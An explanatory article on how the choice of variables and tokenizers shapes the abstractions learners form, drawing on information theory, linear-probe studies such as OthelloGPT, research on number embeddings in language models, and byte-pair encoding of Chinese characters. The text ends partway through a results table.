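# How the choice of variables shapes the abstractions a learner finds

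## What it means to choose variables

In statistics and machine learning, a variable is a quantity that takes different values in different cases, such as a person's height, the brightness of a pixel, or the next word of a sentence. Raw data seldom come with one obvious set of variables. The designers of a language model decide which runs of characters count as single units, and the designers of an image model decide how to cut each photograph into blocks. A neuroscientist with readings from thousands of tiny brain regions merges them into larger regions before asking which of those affect which others. Choosing variables means deciding, before the learning starts, how to group, recombine or average raw data into the quantities that a learner (here, any program that fits itself to data) or a human analyst works with. Different choices can lead from the same data to different abstractions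 and different conclusions about what causes what.

### Variables as functions and as classes

Formally, a variable is a function that assigns a value to every state a system could be in. Peter Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* uses the example of height. Height in inches and height in feet describe the same property, but they assign different numbers to each person in a population, so strictly they are different functions. If the states have probabilities, the function is a random variable.

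A variable can also be described without numbers, by how it sorts states into classes. Two states are in the same class when the variable has the same value in both. Measuring height in inches or in feet sorts people into the same classes and changes only the labels. For discrete variables, whose possible values form a list, *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) includes a proof that the two descriptions are essentially equivalent, so such a variable is, up to relabelling, a way of dividing the states into classes.

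Two variables contain the same information if each is a function of the other. If Y is a function of X but X is not a function of Y, then Y contains less information, because some different values of X give the same value of Y. Claude Shannon built a little-known 1953 article on this idea, and *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) sets out the details.

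### Grouping, re-encoding and coarse-graining

Grouping treats several raw measurements as one variable without losing information. For example, day, month and year can be three entries on a form or a single date.

Re-encoding replaces one set of variables with another from which the first can be recovered exactly. Changing inches to feet is a simple example. Spirtes gives a stranger one, in which a person's height and weight are replaced with height plus weight and height minus weight. No information is lost, since half the sum of the new numbers is the height and half their difference is the weight, but neither new number looks much like a property of a person.

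Coarse-graining replaces detailed variables with a summary that loses information. For example, older blood tests measured total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A total of 200 could be 130 LDL and 70 HDL, or 150 LDL and 50 HDL, and the total alone isn't enough to determine which. Here the LDL and HDL levels are micro-variables, and the total is a macro-variable, which is a variable computed from micro-variables.

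A learner can always merge classes further, but it cannot separate states that its input variables have already merged. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which presents a method for building causal macro-variables out of detailed data, therefore relies on the assumption that the micro-variables have not already merged states that belong in different classes.

Grouping and re-encoding are not harmless, although they look harmless by this standard. A measure of how much information variables carry about one another helps show why.

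### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. An outcome x with probability P(x) has a surprise of log 1/P(x), and the entropy H(X) is the average surprise. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, two independent fair coins have 2, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy is also a lower bound on the average length of the message needed to communicate the outcome.

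Entropy is an amount and says nothing about content. Two coins tossed in different cities have 1 bit each, but it is not the same bit. Mutual information captures the overlap, as the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) stresses that re-encoding X by itself, or Y by itself, does not change the mutual information between them. Moving part of X into Y can change it.

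### Four sensors, two coins

Suppose sensors A and B both report a fair coin U, and sensors C and D both report a second, independent fair coin V. If we see only the sensors, U and V are latent variables, meaning that nobody observes them directly, but an analyst or learner posits or learns them to explain the observed variables. An abstraction is a latent variable or macro-variable that keeps some of the information in the data and discards the rest. U alone is an abstraction of the four readings because it keeps 1 of their 2 bits.

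If we divide the sensors into {A,B} and {C,D}, each group has 1 bit of entropy and all four sensors together have 2, so the groups share 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If we divide them into {A,C} and {B,D} instead, each group reports both coins and has 2 bits. The total is still 2, so the groups share 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Swapping the labels C and D gives the same result for {A,D} and {B,C}, and the same arithmetic applies to the other splits.

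| Split | Shared information | What the groups have in common |
|---|---|---|
| {A,B} and {C,D} | 0 bits | nothing |
| {A,C} and {B,D} | 2 bits | U and V |
| {A,D} and {B,C} | 2 bits | U and V |
| {A} and {B,C,D} | 1 bit | U |

Both rows describe the same data with no information lost, but a learner that looks for what the parts have in common finds nothing in the first row and everything in the second. In the second row, the pair (U,V) is a simple case of a natural latent, a latent variable that makes the parts independent of one another and can be computed from each part alone.

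The result depends on what the learner is trying to model and on how strictly "in common" is defined. A learner that models all four readings jointly has the same 2 bits to find under every split. Delsol and colleagues define the common information of two variables by linking any two values that can occur together. Values connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and what the variables have in common is which cluster their values are in. The {A,C} and {B,D} split has four clusters, one for each outcome of the two coins. If each sensor is independently wrong one time in a hundred, every combination of readings becomes possible, so the clusters merge into one and the common information drops to zero, even though the mutual information falls only from 2 bits to about 1.72. A practical learner therefore has to work with approximate agreement.

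Contrastive learning does roughly this. It trains a learner to distinguish true pairs, which are two views of the same thing, from shuffled pairs, which are views of different things. If the views are {A,C} and {B,D}, true pairs always match and shuffled pairs match a quarter of the time, so the learner can learn to tell them apart. If the views are {A,B} and {C,D}, true and shuffled pairs have identical statistics, so the learner can do no better than guess.

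Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tried this with photographs. They trained a network on pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same image, moved the patches further apart from one run to the next, and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the network's output. As the distance grew, the estimated mutual information between the patches fell, while accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels on both test sets. They also split images by colour channel, for instance red against green and blue, or brightness against the two remaining channels of another colour system. Splits whose halves shared less information gave better accuracy. The experiment shows that more shared information is not always better, because the patches can also share irrelevant detail. The estimate of mutual information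 depends on the network that produces it, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute figures.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews some exact conditions under which such a learner recovers the actual latent variables behind the views. In one model, a latent point is drawn uniformly from a sphere, a second point is drawn near it, and the same process turns both into views. With unlimited mismatched examples, the learner recovers the latent points up to a rotation or reflection. Statisticians call a variable identifiable if the observed data determine it in this way, up to stated ambiguities and under stated assumptions. But these guarantees are for views that someone designed. If the data already come as two views, the conditions are hypotheses that have to be defended in each case.

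### The same information, laid out differently

In the sensor example, the choice of variables changes what information a learner keeps. It can also change how a learner organizes that information internally, and which causal or statistical dependencies an analyst finds. One of these effects can occur without the others.

Layout matters because information can be present and yet hard to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues compare a plain text with its encrypted version in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). With unlimited computing power anyone could turn one into the other, so both have the same mutual information with whatever the text is about. But the encrypted version is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. To account for this, they fix a family of allowed predictors and measure how much better the best of them can predict when given the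 data. If the family includes every possible predictor, this measure equals ordinary mutual information.

A linear probe applies the same idea with a very restricted family. It is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) to test whether a quantity can be read from them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because they take measurements without changing it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, although no layer can add information about the image. However, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature channel over the whole image before probing. At the input, this leaves only the average of each of the three colour channels, so some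 of the 99% error probably reflects this coarse-graining.

Re-encoding alone can determine whether a probe succeeds. Spirtes describes two coins, A and B, using A and a variable for whether the coins are the same or different. This loses no information, because B can be worked out from those two variables. A linear probe given A and B directly can read off either coin, but it cannot tell whether they differ. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the probe would need a weighted sum of A and B that exceeds a threshold only when the coins differ. No such sum exists, because the scores for the two "different" cases add up to the same total as the scores for the two "same" cases, so the "different" scores cannot both be higher than the "same" scores.

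A similar thing happened with OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello to predict legal next moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes for black, white or empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, against 61.8% for always guessing the most likely state. Linear probes for mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Given whose turn it is, each coding determines the other. A non-linear probe reached 98.7% even on black, white or empty, so the activations did contain that information. The simplest reading is that the network stores "mine or yours" along a direction in its internal space, and that converting this to colour requires a "same or different"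 step that a linear probe cannot compute.

So a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a successful probe does not show that the model relies on the information. Nanda and colleagues tested for this reliance separately. They pushed the activations along the probe's directions to flip a square's colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the push. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude that a claim about linear readability means little unless it specifies the model, the place in it, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature. Defining the feature is a choice of variables, which the analyst makes after the learning is over.

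Changing the variables that describe a system can create dependencies between them, even when the system itself stays the same. Two independent fair coins, scored 0 or 1, share 0 bits of information. If we keep the first coin's score but replace the second with the total, we have only re-encoded the pair, since subtracting the first score from the total recovers the second. The total has 1.5 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit remains once the first coin is known, so the first coin and the total share half a bit. An analyst who started with these two variables would find a correlation and might look for its cause in the system.

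### Where the choice enters learning

The choice of variables is most visible in the input, where someone fixes the units a model receives. It also determines what the model has to predict, and in what order. Order doesn't change the total uncertainty under Shannon's measure, because the uncertainty in X plus what remains in Y once X is known equals the uncertainty in Y plus what remains in X once Y is known. It does make a difference to real learners. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. The board-first version was harder to predict, and by their estimate the networks also learned more structure from it. The difference vanished at small computing budgets.

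Many models learn by reconstructing a hidden part of the data, so someone has to choose the unit to hide. In the four-sensor example, a learner can reconstruct A perfectly from B, but if A and B are hidden together, C and D don't help it reconstruct them.

Finally, variables are what people intervene on, meaning what they set from outside the system. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) treats macro-variables as ways of sorting images into classes. Intervening on one means swapping the image for another in which that variable has the new value and the other macro-variables keep their old ones. What counts as the intervention therefore depends on which other variables were chosen. When the variables are averages, the effect of an intervention can also depend on how it is carried out. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ determines Y₁ while Y₂ determines X₂, and an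 analyst sees only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Raising the X average through X₁ also raises the Y average, but raising it through X₂ does not. Someone able to change only X₁ and Y₁ would conclude that X causes Y, while someone able to change only X₂ and Y₂ would conclude the reverse.

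## How language models represent numbers under different tokenizers

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, and its tokenizer divides text into these units. Numbers are convenient for studying how this division affects what a model learns. Tokenizers can represent the same number as one token or several without losing information, and the number's meaning is undisputed, so an experimenter can check exactly what a model has learned about it.

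Llama 3 (Meta), OLMo 2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and Phi-4 (Microsoft) have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, while Qwen, Mistral and Gemma split numbers into single digits. Early versions of Llama also used single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *TokEval* (2026) describes the GPT-4o rule, which splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Such a rule limits how many digits a token can contain but doesn't guarantee that the vocabulary will include tokens of that length. Under two rules that allowed three-digit tokens, UnigramLM, a method for building a vocabulary from training text, produced no token with even two digits in a row.

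How a tokenizer splits numbers affects how well a language model does arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reviews experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better results than longer ones, and splitting long numbers from the right worked better than splitting them from the left. Two studies from 2026 look at what happens inside the network.

### Input tokens and output tokens

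A language model's tokenizer sets the units of both its input and its output. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that researchers have focused on the input and overlooked the output. During training, a model gets one error signal per predicted token, so the size of a token determines how much the network has to compute in one pass.

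To answer 347 + 231 with whole-number tokens, a network has to pick 578 from 1,000 possible tokens in one step. With digit tokens, it makes three choices among ten, each based partly on the digits it has already produced. A random guess has a 1/1000 chance of being right in both cases, and the uncertainty about a uniformly random result is also the same, at about 9.97 bits, or 3.32 per digit. But the error signal is different. With whole-number tokens, a network that puts all its probability on 577 does as badly as one that puts it all on 12, whereas with digit tokens, the 5 and the 7 in 577 would count as correct.

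Ordinary models use the same tokenizer for both input and output, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on three-digit addition, and varied the input and output tokens independently. Each network had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They all used the same 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a filler. Sums never exceeded 999, and only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the error. The researchers trained 720 networks in total, using ten random starts for each of 18 training settings in each of the four conditions.

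They also wrote numbers backwards, with the units digit first, so that 347 became 743. Addition by hand starts from the units because carries move from right to left. In the reversed order, a network that produces digits one at a time can compute each digit without using any it has yet to produce.

| Input | Output | Accuracy | Digits of the result that a linear probe could read at the equals sign |
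|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 1.000 | units only |
| digits | whole number | 0.989 | all three |
| whole number | digits | 0.986 | units only |
| whole number | whole number | 0.853 | all three, the units less clearly |

The accuracies are averages over the five best saved networks in each condition, tested on 500 new problems. Switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 points if the input is digits and by 13.3 points if it is whole numbers. Switching the input in the same way lowers accuracy by 1.4 points if the output is digits and by 13.6 points if it is whole numbers. The two switches are about equally harmful, and most of the drop occurs only when both are made. These four accuracies therefore don't support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that output tokens drive performance and input tokens hardly matter.

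Their case for the output is better supported by the training curves, which looked alike for networks with the same output tokens. A second set of networks, trained on numbers written in the usual order, also supports it. In that set, all eight selected networks with digit output scored 1.000, whichever input they had, while those with whole-number output ranged from 0.870 to 1.000.

The all-whole-number networks got the hundreds digit right 96.4% of the time, the tens digit 92.2% and the units digit 85.7%. This suggests that they computed the rough size of the sum more reliably than its exact value.

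The clearest evidence comes from linear probes that Baeumel and colleagues trained to read each digit of the result from the network's activations at the equals sign, just before the first output token. In networks with digit output, the units digit was readable, but in the last layer the probes' accuracy for the tens digit was only 0.11 with digit input and 0.12 with whole-number input. For the hundreds digit it was 0.10 and 0.18. Guessing gives 0.10. In networks with whole-number output, all three digits were readable by the last layer. So for the same sum, which digits were readable depended on what the network had to produce next.

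Baeumel and colleagues explain this with the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a network computes what its next output token requires and that training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more. The hypothesis doesn't rule out that a network can look ahead.

### Digits in the usual order

Writing numbers backwards makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy. In the usual order, a network adding 347 and 271 has to produce the 6 of 618 first. The hundreds digits add up to only 5, so the network must already have computed the carry from 4 + 7, even though training rewards it only for producing the 6.

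When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, later digits of the result became partly readable at the equals sign, although the error signal there does not reward predicting them. With digit input, the probe's score rose from 0.11 to 0.29 for the second digit and from 0.10 to 0.13 for the third. With whole-number input, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69 for the second digit and from 0.18 to 0.56 for the third. They acknowledge a tension between what training rewards and what the task requires, and argue that the network represents later digits because the current digit depends on them.

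This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any looking ahead could count as required for the current digit. To get the hundreds digit right, the network only needs to know whether the tens column carries. If the digits are random and we ignore carries from the units, someone who knew only that could guess the tens digit of the result correctly 19 times in 100. A score of 0.69 is far above this, so some of these networks represented much more than the carry. The gap between 0.29 and 0.69 is also a problem for an explanation based on output alone, since both sets of networks had the same output tokens and differed only in their input.

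There is some indirect evidence from full-sized models. In earlier work, Baeumel and other colleagues found that models with multi-digit tokens develop separate pathways for hundreds, tens and units, while models with single-digit tokens develop only one. However, those models also use the same tokenizer for input and output. If tokenization does change the task, many published comparisons are harder to interpret. In a survey of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, Baeumel and colleagues found that only 11 reported how the tested models tokenize numbers, while 83 compared models with different kinds of number tokens without mentioning the difference.

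### Fourier spikes and remainders

The second study, by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looks at a different part of the network. When a language model reads a token, it first looks up a list of numbers that it has learned for that token, called the token's embedding. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, the integers from 0 to 999 have 1,000 embeddings. If we put these in order and follow a single coordinate from 0 to 999, we get a curve, and a Fourier transform splits this curve into waves:

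F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, and ν is the frequency. The power at ν is the squared length of F(ν). A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in the power at frequency 1/T relative to neighboring frequencies. A spike at period 2 means something in the embeddings alternates between even and odd numbers, and a spike at period 10 means something repeats every ten numbers.

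Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The spikes also appeared without any learning, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than nearby numbers, so the count rises and falls every ten numbers.

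A more useful property is whether a linear probe can predict n mod T, the remainder when a number n is divided by T. Numbers with the same remainder form a class. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 are all in class 7. Fu and colleagues score probes with Cohen's κ, which here equals (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T). They report it as a percentage, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification.

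It is tempting to think that a spike at period 10 means that the ten classes are separate, but it only means that their averages differ. Let μ(r) be the average embedding of class r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Fu and colleagues prove that

(1/T) Σ ‖μ(r) − μ‖² = Φ/N, summed over r from 0 to T − 1

where Φ is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, and so on up to (T − 1)/T. If Φ is zero, all the classes have the same average, and they show that no linear probe can then beat guessing. But a large Φ doesn't guarantee success. Two groups of people can differ in average height and still overlap almost completely.

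Their proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

The symbol ⌊n/T⌋ means n divided by T, rounded down. Let T = 10 and A = 5. If B is 0.03, then 7 is at 35, 17 at 35.03 and 997 at 37.97, while class 8 starts at 40. Each class has its own stretch of the line, so a linear probe can separate them all. Raising B to 31 leaves 7 at 35 but moves 17 to 66 and 997 to 3,104, so every class is spread over the whole line and mixed with the others. A linear probe can cut a line into at most ten stretches, so its accuracy falls to about 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages of neighbouring classes are still exactly 5 apart, however, so Φ and the spike at period 10 are unchanged.

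This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 200 to 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Linear probes on a transformer reached a κ of 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 for remainders modulo 10. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes scored no better than guessing because the representations within each class varied so much that the classes overlapped. Anyone who looked only at the spikes would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM had learned more about last digits.

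### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition to see how tokenization affects these embeddings. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so long ones took three tokens. In the other, every number and every sum fit in one token. They trained each version with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW (algorithms that adjust a network's weights), and from two random sets of starting weights.

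On nine-digit addition, the spectrum had sharp spikes at the expected periods with both optimizers, and linear probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. On three-digit addition, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random start, and linear probes stayed near chance. A probe that looks for the ten remainders modulo 10 in a circle was 84% accurate on the nine-digit embeddings and 11% accurate on the three-digit ones.

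An example shows where the difference could come from. In three-digit tokens, 248731956 + 517486305 becomes [248, 731, 956] + [517, 486, 305]. We can add these column by column from the right:

- 956 + 305 = 1,261, so the token is 261 and 1 carries over.
- 731 + 486 + 1 = 1,218, so the token is 218 and 1 carries over.
- 248 + 517 + 1 = 766, so the token is 766 and nothing carries over.

The result is [766, 218, 261], or 766218261. Each output token is the sum of the two tokens above it, plus a carry of 0 or 1, modulo 1,000. The network has to produce the same output token for a sum of 1,261 as for 261, just as 13 o'clock and 1 o'clock are the same position on a clock. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, the last digit of the output token in the rightmost column depends only on the last digits of the inputs. Here, 6 + 5 = 11 gives the 1 in 261. These networks use the same vectors to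 read tokens and to predict them, so whatever helps with prediction also shapes the embeddings.

In the three-digit task, sums never exceed 999, so they never wrap round. The last digit of 248 + 517 still depends only on 8 and 7. The network can use this, but it can also treat the numbers as plain quantities, and the training examples don't favour either method.

The example works out neatly because all the numbers have nine digits. According to *TokSuite* (2025), the GPT-4 rule starts a new token after three digits in a row, so 12345 becomes [123, 45]. If we add 67890, or [678, 90], the last column gives 45 + 90 = 135, and the correct token is 35, the sum modulo 100. The sum still wraps and carries, but the modulus depends on how long the numbers are. The network also has to produce 766 before 218, so it has the same problem with carries as Baeumel and colleagues' networks do in the usual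 digit order.

Fu and colleagues then changed the number system. On six-digit addition in base 10, the probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they did the same for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), so a remainder modulo 10, for example, can be worked out from the remainders modulo 2 and 5. The number 16 can't be split this way because its only prime factor is 2. If this explanation is right, the periods come from the way we write numbers rather than from quantity itself. But columns also wrap around in base 16, so wrapping alone is not enough to produce periodic embeddings. The explanation by factors still needs testing on more bases.

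### How much is due to tokenization

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in the number of possible problems as well as in their tokens. There are only 500,500 ways to add two non-negative integers and get at most 999, so the three-digit networks trained on the whole set about 1,000 times and could have memorized it. The number of nine-digit problems is practically unlimited. If we compare only these two tasks, a shortage of problems could explain the missing structure.

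Fu and colleagues address most of this objection with an experiment in the appendix. They kept the task fixed at six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. One tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other had single tokens for most numbers of up to six digits. Only the networks with three-digit groups developed the spikes and the separable classes. The number of possible problems was the same for both, so this is better evidence for an effect of tokenization than the original comparison. The test still isn't perfectly clean, because a six-digit tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each embedding is trained on far fewer examples.

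Tokenization is also far from the only influence. All the networks trained on web text used the Llama 3 tokenizer, and their embeddings still varied a great deal:

| Change, with the tokenizer held fixed | κ for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained with Muon on the original text | 85.4 |
| Same, but trained with AdamW | 72.1 |
| Same, but no number token can interact with another | 45.0 |
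| Same, but numbers swapped for those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Same, but each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The last three rows use Muon. The spikes remained after every change to the text, even the random replacement, which preserves only how common each number is. Architecture also mattered. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, κ rose from chance to 39 for modulo 10 and 85 for modulo 2.

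So a network can learn separable remainder classes from ordinary text, without any training on addition and with every number from 0 to 999 in a single token. The tokenizer's effect is narrower. It determines whether training on addition alone pushes the embeddings towards this structure. The structure also seems to be useful. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of the web-text transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from text with randomly replaced numbers.

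### Two places to look inside a network

The two studies appear to contradict each other. When Baeumel and colleagues' networks output numbers whole, every digit of the result was readable, including the units digit, which is the result modulo 10. Fu and colleagues' three-digit networks also output numbers whole, but probes found no trace of remainders modulo 10 in them.

The findings differ because the two studies probed different places. Baeumel and colleagues probed the network's state at the equals sign, which depends on the problem. A state that identifies 578 among 1,000 possible tokens also determines its digits, 5, 7 and 8. Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings, which are the same for every problem. The embedding of 578 can be anywhere relative to those of 568 and 588, as long as the later layers can turn each pair of inputs into a state that leads to the right output.

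The tests also differ in difficulty. Fu and colleagues tested each probe on numbers it had not seen in training, so the probe could succeed only if members of a class had something in common. Baeumel and colleagues tested theirs on new problems, but they trained each probe on about 4,000 problems with 1,000 possible results, so nearly every result in the test had already come up in training. A probe could therefore do fairly well by learning the results one by one. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two kinds of output, because the same probes failed on the later digits when the output was in digits, but it makes "readable" a weaker claim at the equals sign than in the embeddings.

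The studies agree where they overlap. Baeumel and colleagues also tried a probe for digits laid out in a circle, and it failed on the networks with whole numbers on both sides, the setup in Fu and colleagues' three-digit task. Both groups also found this setup unreliable to train. When Fu and colleagues trained with AdamW from two random starts, only one of the networks generalized to new problems.

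### The same waves in several model families

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from different developers have similar number embeddings, although we might expect them to differ if tokenization shapes those embeddings. The study compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families and found that all of them were sinusoidal, meaning they consist largely of regular waves. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, but the exact figure means little because the researchers chose the largest number that gave perfect agreement. Numbers that were close together in one model's embeddings also tended to be close together in another's, much more so than for a random sample of other tokens.

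However, these three families have very similar tokenizers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, had chosen the same families precisely because each has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. The resemblance goes further than that:

- OLMo 2 took its vocabulary, and its rule for splitting text beforehand, from the tokenizer that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).
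- Llama 3 combined 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken library with 28,000 new ones, mainly for languages other than English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, trace these tokens to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabulary as well.
- Phi-4 uses a tiktoken tokenizer with 100,352 tokens, according to *SHARE* (2026), which is about the size of the GPT-4 vocabulary.

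The finding therefore shows that models with the same number tokens learn similar number embeddings even when their developers, training data and sizes differ. It does not show what happens when the tokens differ. Fu and colleagues' probes of published models cover a slightly wider range of tokenizations. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the first 1,000 integers, yet probes still recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from its embeddings. For remainders modulo 7, probes did no better than chance in most of the models, but κ reached 84.4 in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Decimal notation seems to make some periods easier to learn without ruling out the others.

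One model within the three families, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, is also an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found that its embeddings had little of the wave pattern, although it made errors in only 0.05% of additions, so good arithmetic evidently doesn't require sinusoidal embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so they never tested their claim of near-universality on this model.

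The waves do seem to matter in the other models. Earlier researchers used probes that assume a number's value increases along a straight line, and concluded that embeddings store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues trained a probe built from sine and cosine waves, and it recovered the exact integer almost every time, even for numbers left out of its training. In a small version of Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

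Models with single-digit tokens can't be included in this comparison because they have only ten number embeddings, so any representation of 347 has to form in later layers. In those layers, some features appear under both kinds of tokenizer. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Llama 3 has single tokens for 25 of them, while Mistral splits all 26 into several tokens. In both models, the distances followed the ratio between two numbers more closely than their difference, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. Qwen, which also uses single-digit tokens, showed the same pattern less strongly.

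A feature that looks like a product of tokenization may have another source. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found that six models put extra distance between numbers on either side of 10 and of 100, where numbers gain a digit. Two of the models are versions of Llama 3, in which 9, 10, 99 and 100 are all single tokens. In the other four, numbers also gain a token at 10 and 100. Cacioli concludes that an extra token strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. The results at 100 don't fit the claim about strengthening very well, since the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 than in Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. Llama 3 must have learned the difference between two-digit and three-digit numbers from how people use them in text, because its tokens don't show how many digits they contain.

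## Words and characters in language models

Most language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. The method doesn't use meaning, so it can split a word where no reader would.

### Byte-pair encoding on four short words

Suppose the training text contains only "red" six times, "bed" four times, "do" three times and "redo" twice. At first, every letter is a separate unit. We count the neighbouring pairs, merge the most common one, and count again:

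1. The pair e + d occurs 12 times (6 + 4 + 2), more than any other, so "ed" becomes a token.
2. The pair r + ed occurs 8 times, so "red" becomes a token.
3. The pair b + ed occurs 4 times, so "bed" becomes a token.
4. The pair d + o now occurs 3 times, so "do" becomes a token.

The tokenizer then divides any text by applying the same merges in the same order. "Redo" becomes red + o. Its meaningful parts are "re" and "do", and "do" is in the vocabulary, but the first merge has already joined the d to the e. "Bored", which doesn't occur in the training text, becomes b + o + red.

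Real tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can represent any text. They stop merging when the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Most also split the text at spaces first and never merge across these splits. As *TokSuite* points out, "New York" therefore can't be a single token, however common it is.

*Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) gives examples from GPT-4, whose tokenizer cuts "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", and "misgovern" into "mis", "g" and "overn". The tokenizer leaves "government", "governance" and "governor" whole, as one token each, so nothing in the input shows that they are related.

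### Chinese characters that share a first token

Chinese can be used to test whether such cuts affect a model's judgements. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. For example, 茶 ("tea") and 茎 ("stem") both contain the radical for grass. A language model doesn't see the shapes, but it gets some information about radicals from UTF-8, the standard that turns text into bytes. UTF-8 typically uses three bytes for a Chinese character and orders the characters by radical. 茶 is E8 8C B6 and 茎 is E8 8C 8E. GPT-4 has a token for E8 8C, so both characters begin with the same token.

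The match is imperfect because the last byte has only 64 possible values, so the first two bytes change after every 64 characters, whether or not the radical changes there. In GPT-4o, 骆 ("camel") begins with the same token as 骶 ("tailbone"), although their radicals are horse and bone. 驸 ("extra horse") has the same radical as 骆 but begins with a different token. Haslett calculated that two random characters have the same radical about 2% of the time. For characters with the same first token, the figure is 70% in GPT-4, 94% in GPT-4o and 92% in Llama 3.

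Haslett chose pairs of characters with the same or different radicals and the same or different first tokens, in all four combinations. The three models had to say whether two characters contain the same radical, rate from 1 to 5 how similar the meanings are, and pick the odd one out of five characters, four of which always had the same radical and the same first token.

| Effect of having the same first token | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
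|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering that the radicals match | +22.4 points | +54.2 points | +43.4 points |
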